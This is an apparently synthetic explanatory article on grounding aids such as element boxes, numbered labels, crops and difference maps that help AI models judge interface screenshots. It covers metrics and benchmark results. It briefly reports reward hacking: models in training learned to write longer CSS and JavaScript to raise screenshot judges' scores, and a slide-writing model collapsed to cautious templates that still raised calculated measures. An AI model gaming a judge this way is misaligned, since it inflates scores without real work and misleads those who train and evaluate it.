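# Boxes, labels, close-ups and difference maps for AI judges of interface screenshots

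## How a model judges a screenshot, and what a grounding aid adds

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. Developers use VLMs to check web pages and app screens. A program renders the page, takes a screenshot and asks the VLM to score the page, choose the better of two pages, or list what is wrong. A VLM in this role is a screenshot judge. Teams that train AI models to write front-end code, which produces the part of a program that users see, rely on these judges because people could not look at every page a model produces in training.

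These judges have trouble with small faults. OpenAI warns in its developer documentation that its models struggle with precise spatial localisation, such as reading a chess position, and advises developers to enlarge small text. A grounding aid is anything added to the input to tie the judge's statements to exact places on the screen. Examples include boxes around page elements, numbered labels, rulers, enlarged details and maps of the differences between the screenshot and a reference design.

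The example is an invented pricing page, 1280 pixels wide and 800 high, with three cards side by side for the Basic, Team and Business plans. It has three faults. The Team card's button sits 8 pixels lower than the other two. The label "Billed annually" on the Business card is cut off after "Billed annua". The Basic card's corners have a radius of 4 pixels instead of the 16 used on the other cards, so they look almost square.

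### From HTML to a verdict

A web page starts as HTML text for the content and CSS text for the styling. The browser turns the HTML into a tree of page elements, called the DOM (Document Object Model), and the CSS into a separate tree of style rules. Web.dev's *Understand the critical path* explains that scripts may alter either tree before the browser merges them. *Render-tree Construction, Layout, and Paint* (Grigorik, 2014) describes the remaining steps. The merged tree contains only the visible elements. Before painting them, the browser computes the exact position and size of each one in the layout stage, converting relative measures such as "half the width" into absolute pixels.

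At the layout stage, the misaligned button's top edge is recorded at y = 628 and its two neighbours' top edges at y = 620. After painting, the screenshot shows only a coloured block slightly lower than two others, without the coordinates. Several of the grounding aids restore some of those numbers.

The screenshot then goes to the VLM, which has its own way of cutting it up. In the design that the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes, a vision encoder turns the image into a grid of features, lists of numbers that summarise small areas. A second component compresses each block of 2 × 2 neighbouring features into one visual token, and a language model processes these tokens together with the words of the prompt. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a guide for developers who use Claude, puts the cost at one visual token per patch of 28 × 28 pixels. By that rule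 the pricing page becomes 46 columns and 29 rows, or 1,334 tokens. OpenAI's newer models use patches of 32 × 32 pixels, which makes 1,000. (Both companies' systems shrink a screenshot that exceeds the limits of the chosen model.)

The three faults are tiny compared with this grid. The button's offset is less than a third of the height of one of Anthropic's patches. The wrong radius changes about 50 of the 784 pixels in the patch around each corner, or about 200 of the roughly one million pixels on the page. A token can in principle encode such a difference, but whether it does, and whether the language model uses it, depends on what the model learned in training.

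Finally, the language model writes its verdict as text. *ArtifactsBench* (2025), a benchmark from Tencent's Hunyuan Team for web pages and other visual programs that AI models write, uses a complete pipeline of this kind. A browser without a visible window runs the code at 1024 × 768 pixels and takes three screenshots, before, during and after a scripted interaction. The judge receives the screenshots, the task, the code and a ten-item checklist, and scores each item out of ten.

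### Why judge the picture at all

Programmers usually test code by running it and checking the output, but this works badly for front-end code. *Advancing vision-language models in front-end development via data synthesis* (2025) points out that a test has to assert something about the structure of the page, and many different structures produce the same screen, so a strict test fails good pages. Comparing the code with a reference text has the same weakness. *Design2Code* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which models rebuild web pages from screenshots, adds that a minor difference in code can greatly change how the page looks. According to *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026), many interface defects appear only in the rendering. The clipped label is one of these, since the HTML contains the full phrase "Billed annually" and a check of the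 text would pass it.

The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, notes that a fixed screenshot shows one state of the page and leaves out menus, dialogs and anything else that appears only after a click. The team therefore gives its judge the source code as well as screenshots, which is common practice. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WebDevJudge*, measured how much each input contributes when a model picks the better of two web pages. Across five models, removing the code lowered agreement with human labels by 3.7 to 10.7 percentage points, while removing the screenshot lowered it by 0.3 to 2.6.

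That apparently poor result for screenshots is only weak evidence about how well they work for judging layout and detail, because the human labels covered function and interaction as well as appearance, and the models saw only the opening view of each page. Code also gives models a way to cheat. In the Qwen Team's training runs, models learned to write longer and longer CSS and JavaScript, which raised their scores from judges that used fixed screenshots, with or without the code.

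### A score, a choice or a list

A score is the simplest verdict to use, since a training run or a league table needs a number. But scores are hard to give well, because the judge needs a consistent standard for what a 7 out of 10 looks like, and models tend not to have one. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early test on many kinds of images, reported that Google's Gemini gave most answers about 4 points out of 5 and seldom gave 1 or 2.

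A model doesn't need an absolute standard to choose between two pages. Li and colleagues found that models agreed with people over 8 points more often, on average, when they compared two pages than when they scored each alone. Even so, the best judge reached only about 70% agreement, compared with about 85% for human annotators. Comparison also introduces a bias toward one position. When the researchers swapped the order of the two pages and asked only which one the model preferred, GPT-4.1 kept its verdict in 83% of cases.

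To tell a developer what to repair, the judge has to return a list of faults with their locations, rather than a score or a choice. This is the only form of verdict in which a judge can identify a fault correctly but locate it wrongly. In *ScreenProof*, a benchmark of phone screens, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ask for a verdict of "clean" or "faulty" and then, for each fault, a box, the type of element, the kind of fault and a short reason. They plant most of the faults by changing the page's code, so they can read the altered element's true box from the DOM instead of drawing it by hand. On the pricing page, the ideal answer would contain three boxes.

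### The aids, on the pricing page

DOM boxes come directly from the browser's layout stage. A developer asks the browser for each element's bounding box, the upright rectangle that encloses it, and either draws the boxes on the screenshot or lists their coordinates in the prompt. A list would show the three buttons with top edges at 620, 628 and 620, so the model could find the misalignment by subtraction. The list would not show the other two faults. A card's rectangle is the same whatever its corner radius, and the label's box stays 120 pixels wide even though the last letters are cut off at its edge.

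An overlay known as set-of-marks puts a visible number on each element. The judge can then report a fault at element 7 instead of estimating coordinates, and a program looks up where element 7 is. Each label also hides a few pixels of the page, which may be ones the judge needs to see.

Rulers are tick marks with pixel values along the edges of the screenshot. They would let the judge read off that the clipped label starts near x = 900 and y = 300. Ticks every 100 pixels would barely reveal an 8-pixel offset, so a ruler is more likely to help the judge locate the Team button than notice that it sits too low.

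A crop is a region cut out of the screenshot and shown as its own image, usually enlarged. At four times its original size, a corner with a 16-pixel radius has a 64-pixel radius and covers several patches. But a crop of the Basic card alone shows a card with slightly rounded corners, which is an acceptable design. The corners are a fault only because they differ from those on the other two cards, which the crop leaves out.

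Difference maps need a reference, an image of the page as the designer intended it. A program compares the screenshot with the reference pixel by pixel and marks where they differ. The low button would appear as thin stripes along its top and bottom edges with a smear where its text moved, the label as a few missing letters, and the corners as specks. If a heading wrapped onto a second line, everything below it would shift and most of the map would be marked as different.

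### Measuring boxes and verdicts

A judge's box rarely matches the true box to the pixel, so researchers need a rule for when it counts as correct. The usual rule sets a threshold for intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the clipped label measures 120 × 20 pixels and the judge draws a box of the same size 40 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 20 = 1,600 square pixels and together cover 3,200, so the IoU is 0.5. If the box is instead 10 pixels too low, the boxes share 1,200 square pixels out of 3,600, and the IoU drops to 0.33. The same 10-pixel error on a whole card of 360 × 520 pixels would leave an IoU of 0.96. A fixed threshold is therefore much stricter for small elements, where many of the faults are.

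Sun and colleagues count a finding as correct at an IoU of 0.5 or more and match each finding to at most one true fault. Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, recall is the share of real faults that the judge reports, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose the judge reports four faults on the pricing page, which has three real ones. Two of its findings are the button and the label, with boxes that meet the threshold, and the other two do not exist. Precision is 2/4 = 0.50, recall is 2/3 = 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. If the button's box falls below the threshold, that finding counts as false and the real fault as missed. Precision then drops to 0.25, recall to 0.33 and F1 to 0.29, half its earlier value, even though the judge noticed the same faults.

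F1 can also overrate a judge that raises many false alarms. In one *ScreenProof* test, the judge decides only whether each of 600 Android screenshots has a display fault, and half of them do. A judge that flags all 600 has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Researchers therefore also report the false alarm rate, which is the share of clean pages on which the judge finds a fault.

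A judge's scores and choices are evaluated by how well they agree with those of people. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that the judge and the human raters put in the same order. Four versions of the pricing page make six pairs, so a judge that orders five of those pairs as people do reaches 83%. Whether ties are included makes a large difference. When two experts re-labelled 100 pairs for *WebDevJudge* without detailed criteria, they agreed on 65% of pairs with ties included and 91% with ties left out.

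Raw agreement can also arise by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a person accepts 60 of 100 pages, the judge accepts 70, and they agree on 80. Two raters who accepted pages at random at those rates would agree on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of pages. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the person had accepted 90 pages and the judge all 100, raw agreement and chance agreement would both be 90%, so kappa would be 0.

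### Placing, detecting and weighing

An aid may help a judge to place a fault (point to the right spot), to detect it (notice that something is wrong) or to weigh it (let it count for as much as it would with a person). A judge can be good at one of these and poor at another, just as its results can differ across the measures above. An aid may therefore not bring all three improvements, though people who build judges often hope it will.

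A grounding aid can help a judge place faults more accurately without helping it detect more of them. If the judge notices the low button but boxes the wrong card, numbered labels might correct the box without revealing any new faults. Sun and colleagues' results give some indication of how much this matters. When they relaxed the IoU threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, the F1 of Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 0.37 to 0.43 on the same answers, so some of its apparent misses, though not most, were loosely drawn boxes.

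Their repair experiment shows the difference between the two more clearly. They gave a second model 85 pages with one planted style fault each. When Argon decided only which pages needed repair, the second model fixed 72% of the faults. When Argon also passed on its findings, with instructions to change nothing else, the second model fixed 55%, because a finding about the wrong element kept it from fixing the real fault.

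Recognising a defect in a known place also seems easier than finding one. Leading models correctly named a defect marked with a red box in 41 to 59 of 70 cases. The same models missed at least half of the planted defects on unmarked screens in the main test. The two sets of screens differ, so these results suggest a gap but don't measure it. They are still a reason to check whether an aid helps the judge find defects or already shows where they are.

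A grounding aid helps even less with weighing the differences. A judge with a perfect difference map could list all three faults on the pricing page and mark it down heavily, while people might mind only the label and not care about the corner radius. Si and colleagues asked people to compare 100 web pages with copies that GPT-4V had made from screenshots. The raters considered only 49% of the copies close enough to replace the original, yet they thought the copy was better designed in 64% of cases. A judge that took points off for every difference from the original would often have disagreed with the raters, even if it had identified the differences correctly.

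Conversely, a model can agree with people based on a general impression without noticing any of the faults. In *WebDevJudge*, models that compared two pages without criteria agreed with human labels about as often as models that worked through a detailed list. More thorough inspection did not by itself bring those judges closer to people, but written criteria are not grounding aids, and drawn boxes or crops might do better.

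## What judges miss on an unmarked screenshot

Sun and colleagues give the most detailed account of how screenshot judges fail without grounding aids. Their main test has 2,765 phone screenshots, of which 607 are clean (120 real and 487 generated) and the other 2,158 each have one planted fault. The judge sees only the screenshot, without the page's code or a reference design.

Of the total, 920 are general faults, which would be wrong in any app, such as a missing image, overlapping elements or text that runs off the screen. The other 1,238 are style faults, in which one element does not match the rest of its page. In 576 cases the researchers changed an element's corner radius, colour, surface material or icon without changing its siblings, the other elements of its kind. In 662 cases they swapped a whole component, such as a tab bar, for one from another design system. The squarer corners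 of the Basic card on the pricing page would count as a style fault.

A separate test of text layout has 367 faults, such as letters that touch or a word broken in the middle, along with 75 clean pages and 71 "hard negatives". The researchers make a hard negative by applying the same change to every sibling element. For example, unusually wide letter spacing is a fault when only one of five menu labels has it, but when all five do, the page is consistent and the judge should not report a fault.

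### False alarms on clean pages

The table shows how five leading commercial models did on the main test. The last row gives the results for ProofJudge, a small model that the researchers trained for the task.

| Judge | Clean real pages flagged | Clean generated pages flagged | General faults found | Style faults found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 18% | 38% | 41% | 35% | 0.37 |
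| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 82% | 49% | 49% | 22% | 0.31 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 38% | 36% | 45% | 32% | 25% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 66% | 40% | 26% | 22% | 0.26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50% | 45% | 31% | 17% | 20% | 0.22 |
| ProofJudge | 2% | 9% | 59% | 25% | 62% | 0.48 |

Of the commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 found the most faults, but it also flagged most of the clean pages. Gemini 4 Argon flagged the least, but that still included nearly one clean page in five. Open models did far worse. Of the nine tested without further training, the best reached an F1 of 0.15, and four flagged almost every clean page.

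False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in real use than in this test, where only 22% of the pages are clean. Two AI judges that checked pages by leading generators for general faults found one on 8% to 14% of them. If 100 out of 1,000 generated pages have a fault, a judge that flags 18% of clean pages will flag 162 of them. Even if it also catches all 100 faulty pages, 62% of the pages it sends to a reviewer will be clean. At a false alarm rate of 82%, that share rises to 88%.

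Some of the alarms may be correct, since a page can have a fault that nobody planted, but wrong labels explain only a little of the problem. One of the researchers checked 481 test items by hand and found wrong labels on 85 of them, including clean pages with a real fault and planted changes that were hidden or looked fine. Leaving those items out changed no judge's F1 by more than 0.01. In a second check, three AI judges searched 75 supposedly clean generated pages. On 13 of these, two judges boxed the same place, such as a send button cut off at the edge of the screen. With the faulty pages removed, Argon still flagged 16% of the clean generated pages and gpt-6.1-sol flagged 39%.

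The cause may be that both models often react to wide spacing itself, without checking whether the neighbouring labels have it too. Argon flagged 56% of the hard negatives, compared with 32% of the clean pages in the same test, and gpt-6.1-sol flagged 68% compared with 49%.

### Which faults go unseen

How often a judge finds a fault depends heavily on the kind of fault. The next table combines results from the two tests, ordered by Argon's success.

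| Fault | Number tested | Gemini 4 Argon | gpt-6.1-sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | ProofJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word broken in the middle | 50 | 86% | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| Label cut with an ellipsis although it has room | 72 | 81% | 81% | 82% | 96% |
| Corner radius unlike its siblings' | 86 | 53% | 47% | 66% | 41% |
| Colour unlike its siblings' | 179 | 50% | 40% | 65% | 41% |
| Surface material unlike its siblings' | 123 | 45% | 54% | 71% | 44% |
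| Component from another design system | 662 | 43% | 30% | 48% | 20% |
| Letter spacing wider than its siblings' | 46 | 41% | 59% | 80% | 46% |
| Foreign icon that visibly clashes | 19 | 26% | 21% | 32% | 16% |
| One word or character alone on the last line | 73 | 22% | 25% | 55% | 14% |
| Letters that touch | 66 | 17% | 27% | 73% | 5% |
| Foreign icon that looks normal on its page | 43 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

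The two easiest faults to find, a broken word and a stray ellipsis, change how the text reads, so a model that transcribes the label will come across them. Letters that touch still spell the same word, so reading the text does not reveal the fault. The change is also tiny. In the mildest version, the researchers tightened the spacing by 0.08 of the font size, which in 16-pixel type moves each letter about 1.3 pixels closer to the one before it. Argon found 3% of these faults and gpt-6.1-sol found 9%. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better on touching letters overall, but it flagged 80% of the clean pages in that test, so its boxes are weak evidence of a fault.

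Many of the colour faults are subtle too. Typically, only 2.6% of the pixels inside the element's box change, because the altered colour is a thin accent within a large control.

The commercial models each found between 5% and 19% of the 188 icon faults. But when three AI judges examined 62 of the icons without seeing the labels, their majority decided that 43 looked normal on the page. One example is a back arrow in a design language that uses a chevron. Nobody would object to the arrow without knowing that rule, so such items test knowledge of a brand more than the ability to see faults. The best model found about a third of the 19 icons that do clash visibly.

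*GUITestScape* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in working apps. It let AI agents explore 61 Android apps with 508 known defects, and scored whether an agent reached the right place separately from whether it reported the defect. On average, six general models reached the right place 85% of the time but reported only 36% of the defects. Layout was harder than content. GPT-6 Astra reported 56% of the defects in text and images, such as garbled words and broken icons, and 47% of those in layout, such as overlaps and misalignments. Eleven of the 13 systems had a lower F1 on layout than on content. Chen and colleagues suggest that layout is harder because judging it requires knowing what that app should look like, while garbled text is wrong on any screen.

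### Knowing a fault and finding it

A judge might miss a fault because it doesn't know that it counts as one, or because it doesn't notice it on the page. Sun and colleagues tried to separate these two causes. They first asked five commercial models general design questions in text alone, and every readable answer was correct. They then gave the models the red-box test, which was multiple choice, so guessing would have scored 17%. Argon did best, with 59 of 70 correct (84%), though it had found only about 40% of the faults on unmarked screens.

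The probe cannot show that drawing boxes on a screenshot doubles a judge's success, because its single box always surrounds a real defect. The box reveals both that something is wrong and where, and the answer options narrow down what it could be. No box surrounds a sound element, so the model has no chance to raise a false alarm. A controlled experiment would use the same faulty and clean screens twice, once unmarked and once with boxes around all the elements, and ask the model the same open question both times.

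The probe still suggests a gap between naming defects and finding them. The gap is especially clear in an earlier version of ProofJudge, which named 60 of the 70 boxed defects, slightly more than Argon, but also flagged 87% of the normal screens in a set of real Android screenshots.

More thinking time does not seem to close the gap. Sun and colleagues ran gpt-6.1-sol at five levels of reasoning effort on 138 pages. Its F1 stayed between 0.19 and 0.24, while the time per page rose from 14 to 70 seconds. Argon did no better at high effort than at its default. Repeated runs at the same setting differed by up to 0.08, so the test could have missed a small gain, but probably not a large one.

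The same pattern appears outside interfaces. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with errors involving text and symbols. A news report by Rojas (2026), *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, breaks the figure down, with misjudged positions, directions or paths accounting for 31% and miscounted objects for 23%. These are shares of the wrong answers, so they don't measure how often models misread a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, even though at least one of five models had wrongly answered each seed question that the researchers used to build the others.

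Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, *HumanSightBench*, by keeping only questions that three people had all answered correctly and then removing those that models had mastered. GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 65.6% within three tries. It solved 83% of the fine-discrimination questions but only 27.5% of the counting questions. This gap fits the red-box result, since models find it easier to answer a specific question about a detail than to list everything in a picture, which is closer to what checking a page for faults requires.

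### ProofJudge, a small trained critic

A developer can train a small model to find faults instead of adding aids to a large model's input. Sun and colleagues built ProofJudge from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They trained it on 17,285 examples, of which 42% were clean and the rest had one to four faults. They count its findings only if it assigns a probability below about 1.1% to the page being clean.

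Without the cutoff, ProofJudge's F1 is 0.46, almost the same as with it, but it flags 25% of clean real pages and 58% of clean generated ones. This suggests that the cutoff prevents many false flags on clean pages, while nearly all of the lead in F1 comes from training. ProofJudge costs an estimated $0.04 per 1,000 pages, compared with $4.42 for Argon.

The researchers trained only the language model and left the vision encoder unchanged. The original Qwen model scored an F1 of 0.04, partly because 282 of its answers were unreadable. Since the encoder stayed the same, the visual tokens must already have held enough information to reveal many of the faults, but the original model failed to use it. A general model may not need a sharper picture to find those faults. Touching letters could be an exception, as ProofJudge found only 5% of them.

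ProofJudge found 25% of the style faults, against Argon's 41%. The same program made the training and test faults, though on different pages, which gives ProofJudge an advantage over models that never saw such examples. The researchers also scored seven variants on the main test before choosing one. On the 576 pages of the test's first version, ProofJudge only tied with Argon, at 0.31.

The ranking reverses on real screenshots. The 600 Android screenshots in the verdict-only test come from OwlEye, a collection of screens with display problems such as missing images, blur and overlapping text. Argon caught 96% of the faulty screens and flagged 28% of the normal ones, for an F1 of 0.86. ProofJudge caught 71% and flagged 25%, for an F1 of 0.72. The other commercial models caught almost all the faulty screens but flagged at least half of the normal ones.

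In one failed training run, the researchers added 2,592 real screenshots, all labelled clean, to the training data of an earlier version of the critic. The resulting model flagged none of OwlEye's faulty screens because it had learned to treat real screenshots as clean.

Mao, Fang and colleagues (2026) also got good results from a small model. In *Reasoning for Mobile User Experience with Multimodal LLMs*, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to diagnose problems such as a pop-up that covers a button. It answered 80% of their questions correctly, compared with 66% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. But Sonnet is an older model, and each question offered two or three answers, so the test involved little searching.

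A trained critic can also filter pages for a general judge. When gpt-6.1-sol judged only the pages that ProofJudge had flagged, its false alarm rate fell from 38% to 1% on real pages and from 36% to 4% on generated ones. But recall also fell, from 37% to 28%, and F1 hardly changed. With Argon as the judge and the same filter, F1 fell from 0.37 to 0.33.

### When a wrong finding misdirects a repair

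In the repair experiment, the second model fixed 55% of the faults when it followed Argon's findings. It fixed 95% when it had the page's code and screenshot but no hint, though it also changed 12% of 40 clean pages. When it was given the true fault and its location, it again fixed 95% and left every clean page unchanged.

Correct findings were valuable mainly because they protected the clean pages. Argon's findings led the model to alter 15% of the clean pages, while ProofJudge's led it to alter none. But ProofJudge missed so many of the subtle faults that the model repaired only 25% of them.

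These figures probably understate the value of a good location. The second model could read the stylesheet, where an odd corner radius is easy to spot because it is written as a number. Someone repairing an app from a screenshot alone would depend more on the judge's box, but Sun and colleagues did not test that case. They also ran each condition only once.

### Which aid could address which failure

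Numbered labels, DOM boxes and rulers could most obviously help when a judge draws a box in the wrong place. Correcting those boxes would have limited benefit, because most of Argon's errors are missed faults or reports of faults that don't exist.

DOM coordinates could also help a judge detect overlaps, undersized buttons and text that runs off the screen. They don't help with a wrong colour or corner radius, because a bounding box doesn't include those values, although the browser stores them too.

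An enlarged crop would probably help a judge see touching letters and thin coloured accents. For a style fault, the crop has to include another element of the same kind for comparison. An icon that breaks only a brand's convention will look fine at any size, so the judge needs either the written rules or a reference design. With a reference design, a difference map could mark the icon. It could also mark where an item is missing, and it might spare the judge a comparison by eye, since models also overlook differences between two screenshots.

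False alarms are harder to address with an aid. A difference map can rule out areas where the page matches its reference, and a crop lets the judge look again at a suspected fault. Neither helps when the judge correctly sees that the spacing in a hard negative is wide and even but still calls it a fault. Labeling every element of a clean page could even increase false alarms. So far, the clearest reduction has come from ProofJudge's training on clean pages and its strict cutoff, without any grounding aid.

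## Boxes and numbered labels drawn on page elements

The browser's list of element rectangles is long and includes many elements that users can't see. It also uses different coordinates from the image the model receives. Most of the work in making an overlay is cleaning the list and converting the coordinates.

### From the page to a list of rectangles

A program first opens the page in an automated browser and runs a short script that gets each element's bounding box with the standard command, getBoundingClientRect. According to MDN's *Element*, a reference page for web developers, this command returns the smallest rectangle that contains the whole element, including its border and padding (the space between the border and the content). Two buttons can therefore have identical boxes even if the text in one sits too low.

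The command measures from the top left corner of the browser window. If a user scrolls down 500 pixels, the command returns a top edge of 200 pixels for an element 700 pixels below the top of the page. For a screenshot of the whole page, the script has to add the scroll distance back.

*Moving Beyond Sparse Grounding with Complete Screen Parsing Supervision* (Gurbuz, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process used to build ScreenParse, a dataset of 771,000 web page screenshots with boxes around 21 million elements, or about 27 per screenshot. A program opens each page in a 1440 × 900 pixel window with animations switched off and waits 0.8 seconds for the page to settle. The coordinates of elements in an iframe, a separate page embedded in the main one, are measured from the corner of that frame, so the program converts them to page coordinates. For example, an input field at (20,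 40) in a frame that starts at (400, 300) gets the page coordinates (420, 340).

The program then removes boxes without width or height, boxes almost entirely outside the window, and boxes smaller than 4 square pixels that don't mark an important control. It also removes most boxes that cover more than half the window, because these tend to be wrappers around the whole page.

Smaller wrappers need a separate step. Web developers often nest a button in one or two containers of nearly the same size, and a judge that saw all the boxes might mistake one button for three. Gurbuz and colleagues treat two boxes as duplicates when their IoU reaches 0.95, and prefer to keep the one that belongs to an interactive or meaningful element. Suppose a button measures 300 × 48 pixels and its wrapper extends one pixel further on every side. The button covers 14,400 square pixels and the wrapper 15,100, so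 the IoU is 0.954 and the wrapper's box is removed. If the wrapper extends two pixels instead, the IoU falls to 0.91 and both boxes stay.

These rules suit a dataset of normal elements, but they could remove faults that a judge should report, such as an image that failed to load and shrank to a height of zero, or a button that slid off the edge of the screen. A later cleaning step in ScreenParse merges boxes of the same class when their IoU is above 0.65, which could delete one of two labels printed on top of each other. A developer could avoid losing these faults by checking the discarded boxes before leaving them off the image.

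The list can also omit plainly visible elements. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026), a study of AI agents on smartphones, describes an Android settings screen with entries for network, apps, battery, storage and more. The extracted list contained only a few of these entries, so an overlay made from it would have left most of the screen unmarked.

### One box in three coordinate systems

Browsers lay out pages in CSS pixels, but a sharp display uses several physical pixels to show each one. The device pixel ratio is the number of physical pixels along each side of a CSS pixel. With a ratio of 2, a screenshot of a 1920 × 1080 window measures 3840 × 2160, and a 300 × 48 button at (100, 200) becomes 600 × 96 at (200, 400).

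The model may then shrink the image. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, Claude 4.7 and later models reduce a screenshot of that size to 2576 × 1449, and other Claude models reduce it to 1456 × 819. The coordinates shrink by the same factor, 0.671 (2576 / 3840) for Claude 4.7 and later models and 0.379 (1456 / 3840) for the others.

| Stage | Image size | Button's left and top | Button's size |
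|---|---|---|---|
| CSS pixels | 1920 × 1080 | 100, 200 | 300 × 48 |
| Screenshot at ratio 2 | 3840 × 2160 | 200, 400 | 600 × 96 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576 × 1449 | 134, 268 | 403 × 64 |
| Other Claude models | 1456 × 819 | 76, 152 | 228 × 36 |

Claude answers in the coordinates of the shrunken image. To find the element in the DOM, a program has to divide those coordinates by 0.671 and then by 2. If it only halves them, it places the button's top edge at 134 and its bottom edge at 166, while the actual button extends from 200 to 248. The two boxes don't overlap, so a correct finding counts as a miss.

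Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* advises developers to shrink screenshots themselves before sending them, so that the model and the program work on the same image. Drawing the labels after shrinking also lets developers choose a legible size. A label drawn 20 pixels high on the 3840-pixel screenshot would shrink to 13 pixels for a newer Claude model and less than 8 for the others.

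Rendering at a ratio of 1 avoids both conversions, because the newer models accept 1920 × 1080 unchanged, but it loses some detail. The shrunken double-resolution screenshot still has 1.34 pixels for each CSS pixel, so a misalignment of 8 CSS pixels covers nearly 11 image pixels. However, that screenshot uses 4,784 visual tokens, compared with 2,691 at a ratio of 1.

### Drawn, listed or calculated

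Once the list is clean, a developer can draw the boxes on the image, pass their coordinates to the model as text, or calculate directly from the coordinates without the model.

With drawn boxes, the judge still has to detect the difference between two positions. On the pricing page, the box around the Team button would sit 8 pixels lower than the boxes around the neighbouring buttons, and a judge that misses the low button could also miss the low box.

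A text list contains exact values, and each line might give an element's number, type, text and four coordinates. *Spider2-V* (2024), a benchmark for AI agents that operate data software, combines numbered boxes on the screenshot with a table of elements. The table's index column uses the same numbers as the boxes, so the model can look up a boxed element in the table.

With a list, the model has to make the comparisons itself. A ScreenParse page with 27 elements has 27 × 26 / 2 = 351 pairs, any of which might overlap. A program can test them all almost instantly. If each rectangle has a left, top, right and bottom edge, two rectangles A and B overlap when both of these values are positive:

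- overlap width = min(right A, right B) − max(left A, left B)
- overlap height = min(bottom A, bottom B) − max(top A, top B)

The button from the conversion example extends from (100, 200) to (400, 248). Suppose a label of 120 × 30 pixels extends from (380, 236) to (500, 266). The overlap is 400 − 380 = 20 pixels wide and 248 − 236 = 12 pixels high, so it covers 240 square pixels, or 6.7% of the label. If the label started at x = 400, the overlap width would be 0 and the elements would only touch.

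Similar arithmetic can check whether one element lies inside another or in the correct part of the page. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for agents that turn web research into documents and slides, tests every pair of elements for overlap. It also uses containment and centre points to check requirements such as a logo in the top right corner. It uses a language model mainly for questions of meaning, such as whether a summary matches its source.

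### Which faults calculation can settle

*AeSlides* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares calculated measures with VLM judges at finding faults in slides that AI models wrote in HTML. Six annotators with experience in slide design labelled the faults. To find collisions, the program looks for elements whose boxes overlap although neither contains the other in the DOM, elements that stick out of their containers, and elements that run off the slide. Other measures use the size of the rendered slide, the variation between nearby pixels (for empty space) and the centre of visual weight. The table gives the F1 of each method, and the VLM column shows the best of three OpenAI models.

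| Fault | Calculation | Best VLM | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted aspect ratio | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Too much empty space | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Colliding elements | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Visual imbalance | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

Calculation did better than the models on all four faults. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the three models, accepted the aspect ratio of nearly every slide, even when the slide was almost square. Checking 50,000 slides with it cost about $200, while calculation cost almost nothing. The models date from 2025, so current ones may match calculation on some faults, though they would still cost more.

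The lead was small on collisions, even though detecting overlap takes only arithmetic. The hard part is deciding which overlaps are faults. Pan and colleagues ignore watermarks, faint backgrounds, corner badges and annotation labels unless these cover the main content, and they weight the remaining collisions differently. They had to refine these rules repeatedly, and they consider some of the human labels borderline.

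Alignment raises the same difficulty. *PLAYGROUND* (2026), which tests AI systems that arrange text and images into designs, measures how closely elements agree on at least one of six coordinates, taken from their edges and centres. If the Team button is centred under its heading, it passes this test even though it sits 8 pixels too low. To catch the fault, a program needs a rule that groups the three buttons as a row, so that it can compare their top edges. *PLAYGROUND* uses its rule-based measures only to complement a VLM's evaluation, because they cover specific properties and not the quality of the whole design.

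A script can detect a fault by calculation when the rule is clear, such as an element beyond the edge of the page, uneven gaps in a row that should be regular, a button below a minimum size, or text that doesn't fit in its box. It can detect the clipped label on the pricing page if it reads the text's rectangle as well as the element's. If "Billed annually" needs 135 pixels and its box is 120 pixels wide, the last letters must be missing. To check the corner radius, the script also has to query the element's style.

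But numbers alone don't show whether a difference is intended. Many pricing pages raise the middle card to promote that plan, so its button sits higher or lower than the buttons beside it. A judge also has to decide whether a colour fits, whether the most important text stands out and how much a fault matters.

*AesCode* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly in its benchmark for models that write posters, slides and dashboards as code. Programs check the required text, the data in charts and tables, and whether everything stays on the canvas. A VLM answers about 36 yes-or-no questions per page on content, layout and style. The benchmark relies on the VLM to detect collisions, whereas Pan and colleagues calculate them.

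Gao and colleagues' results show that a geometric check reveals little about appearance. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an older open model, scored nearly as high as GPT-5.5 on the canvas check (84% vs. 86%) but far lower on the VLM's questions (24% vs. 67%).

Pan and colleagues also used their calculated measures to train a model that writes slides. People rated its slides at 3.56 on average, up from 3.31 before training, so the measures capture something people care about. But when the researchers removed the term that kept the model close to its original behaviour, it produced only a few cautious templates. All four measures still improved further, so a judge that relied on them alone would have scored the templates above the earlier slides.

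### Set-of-marks in 2023

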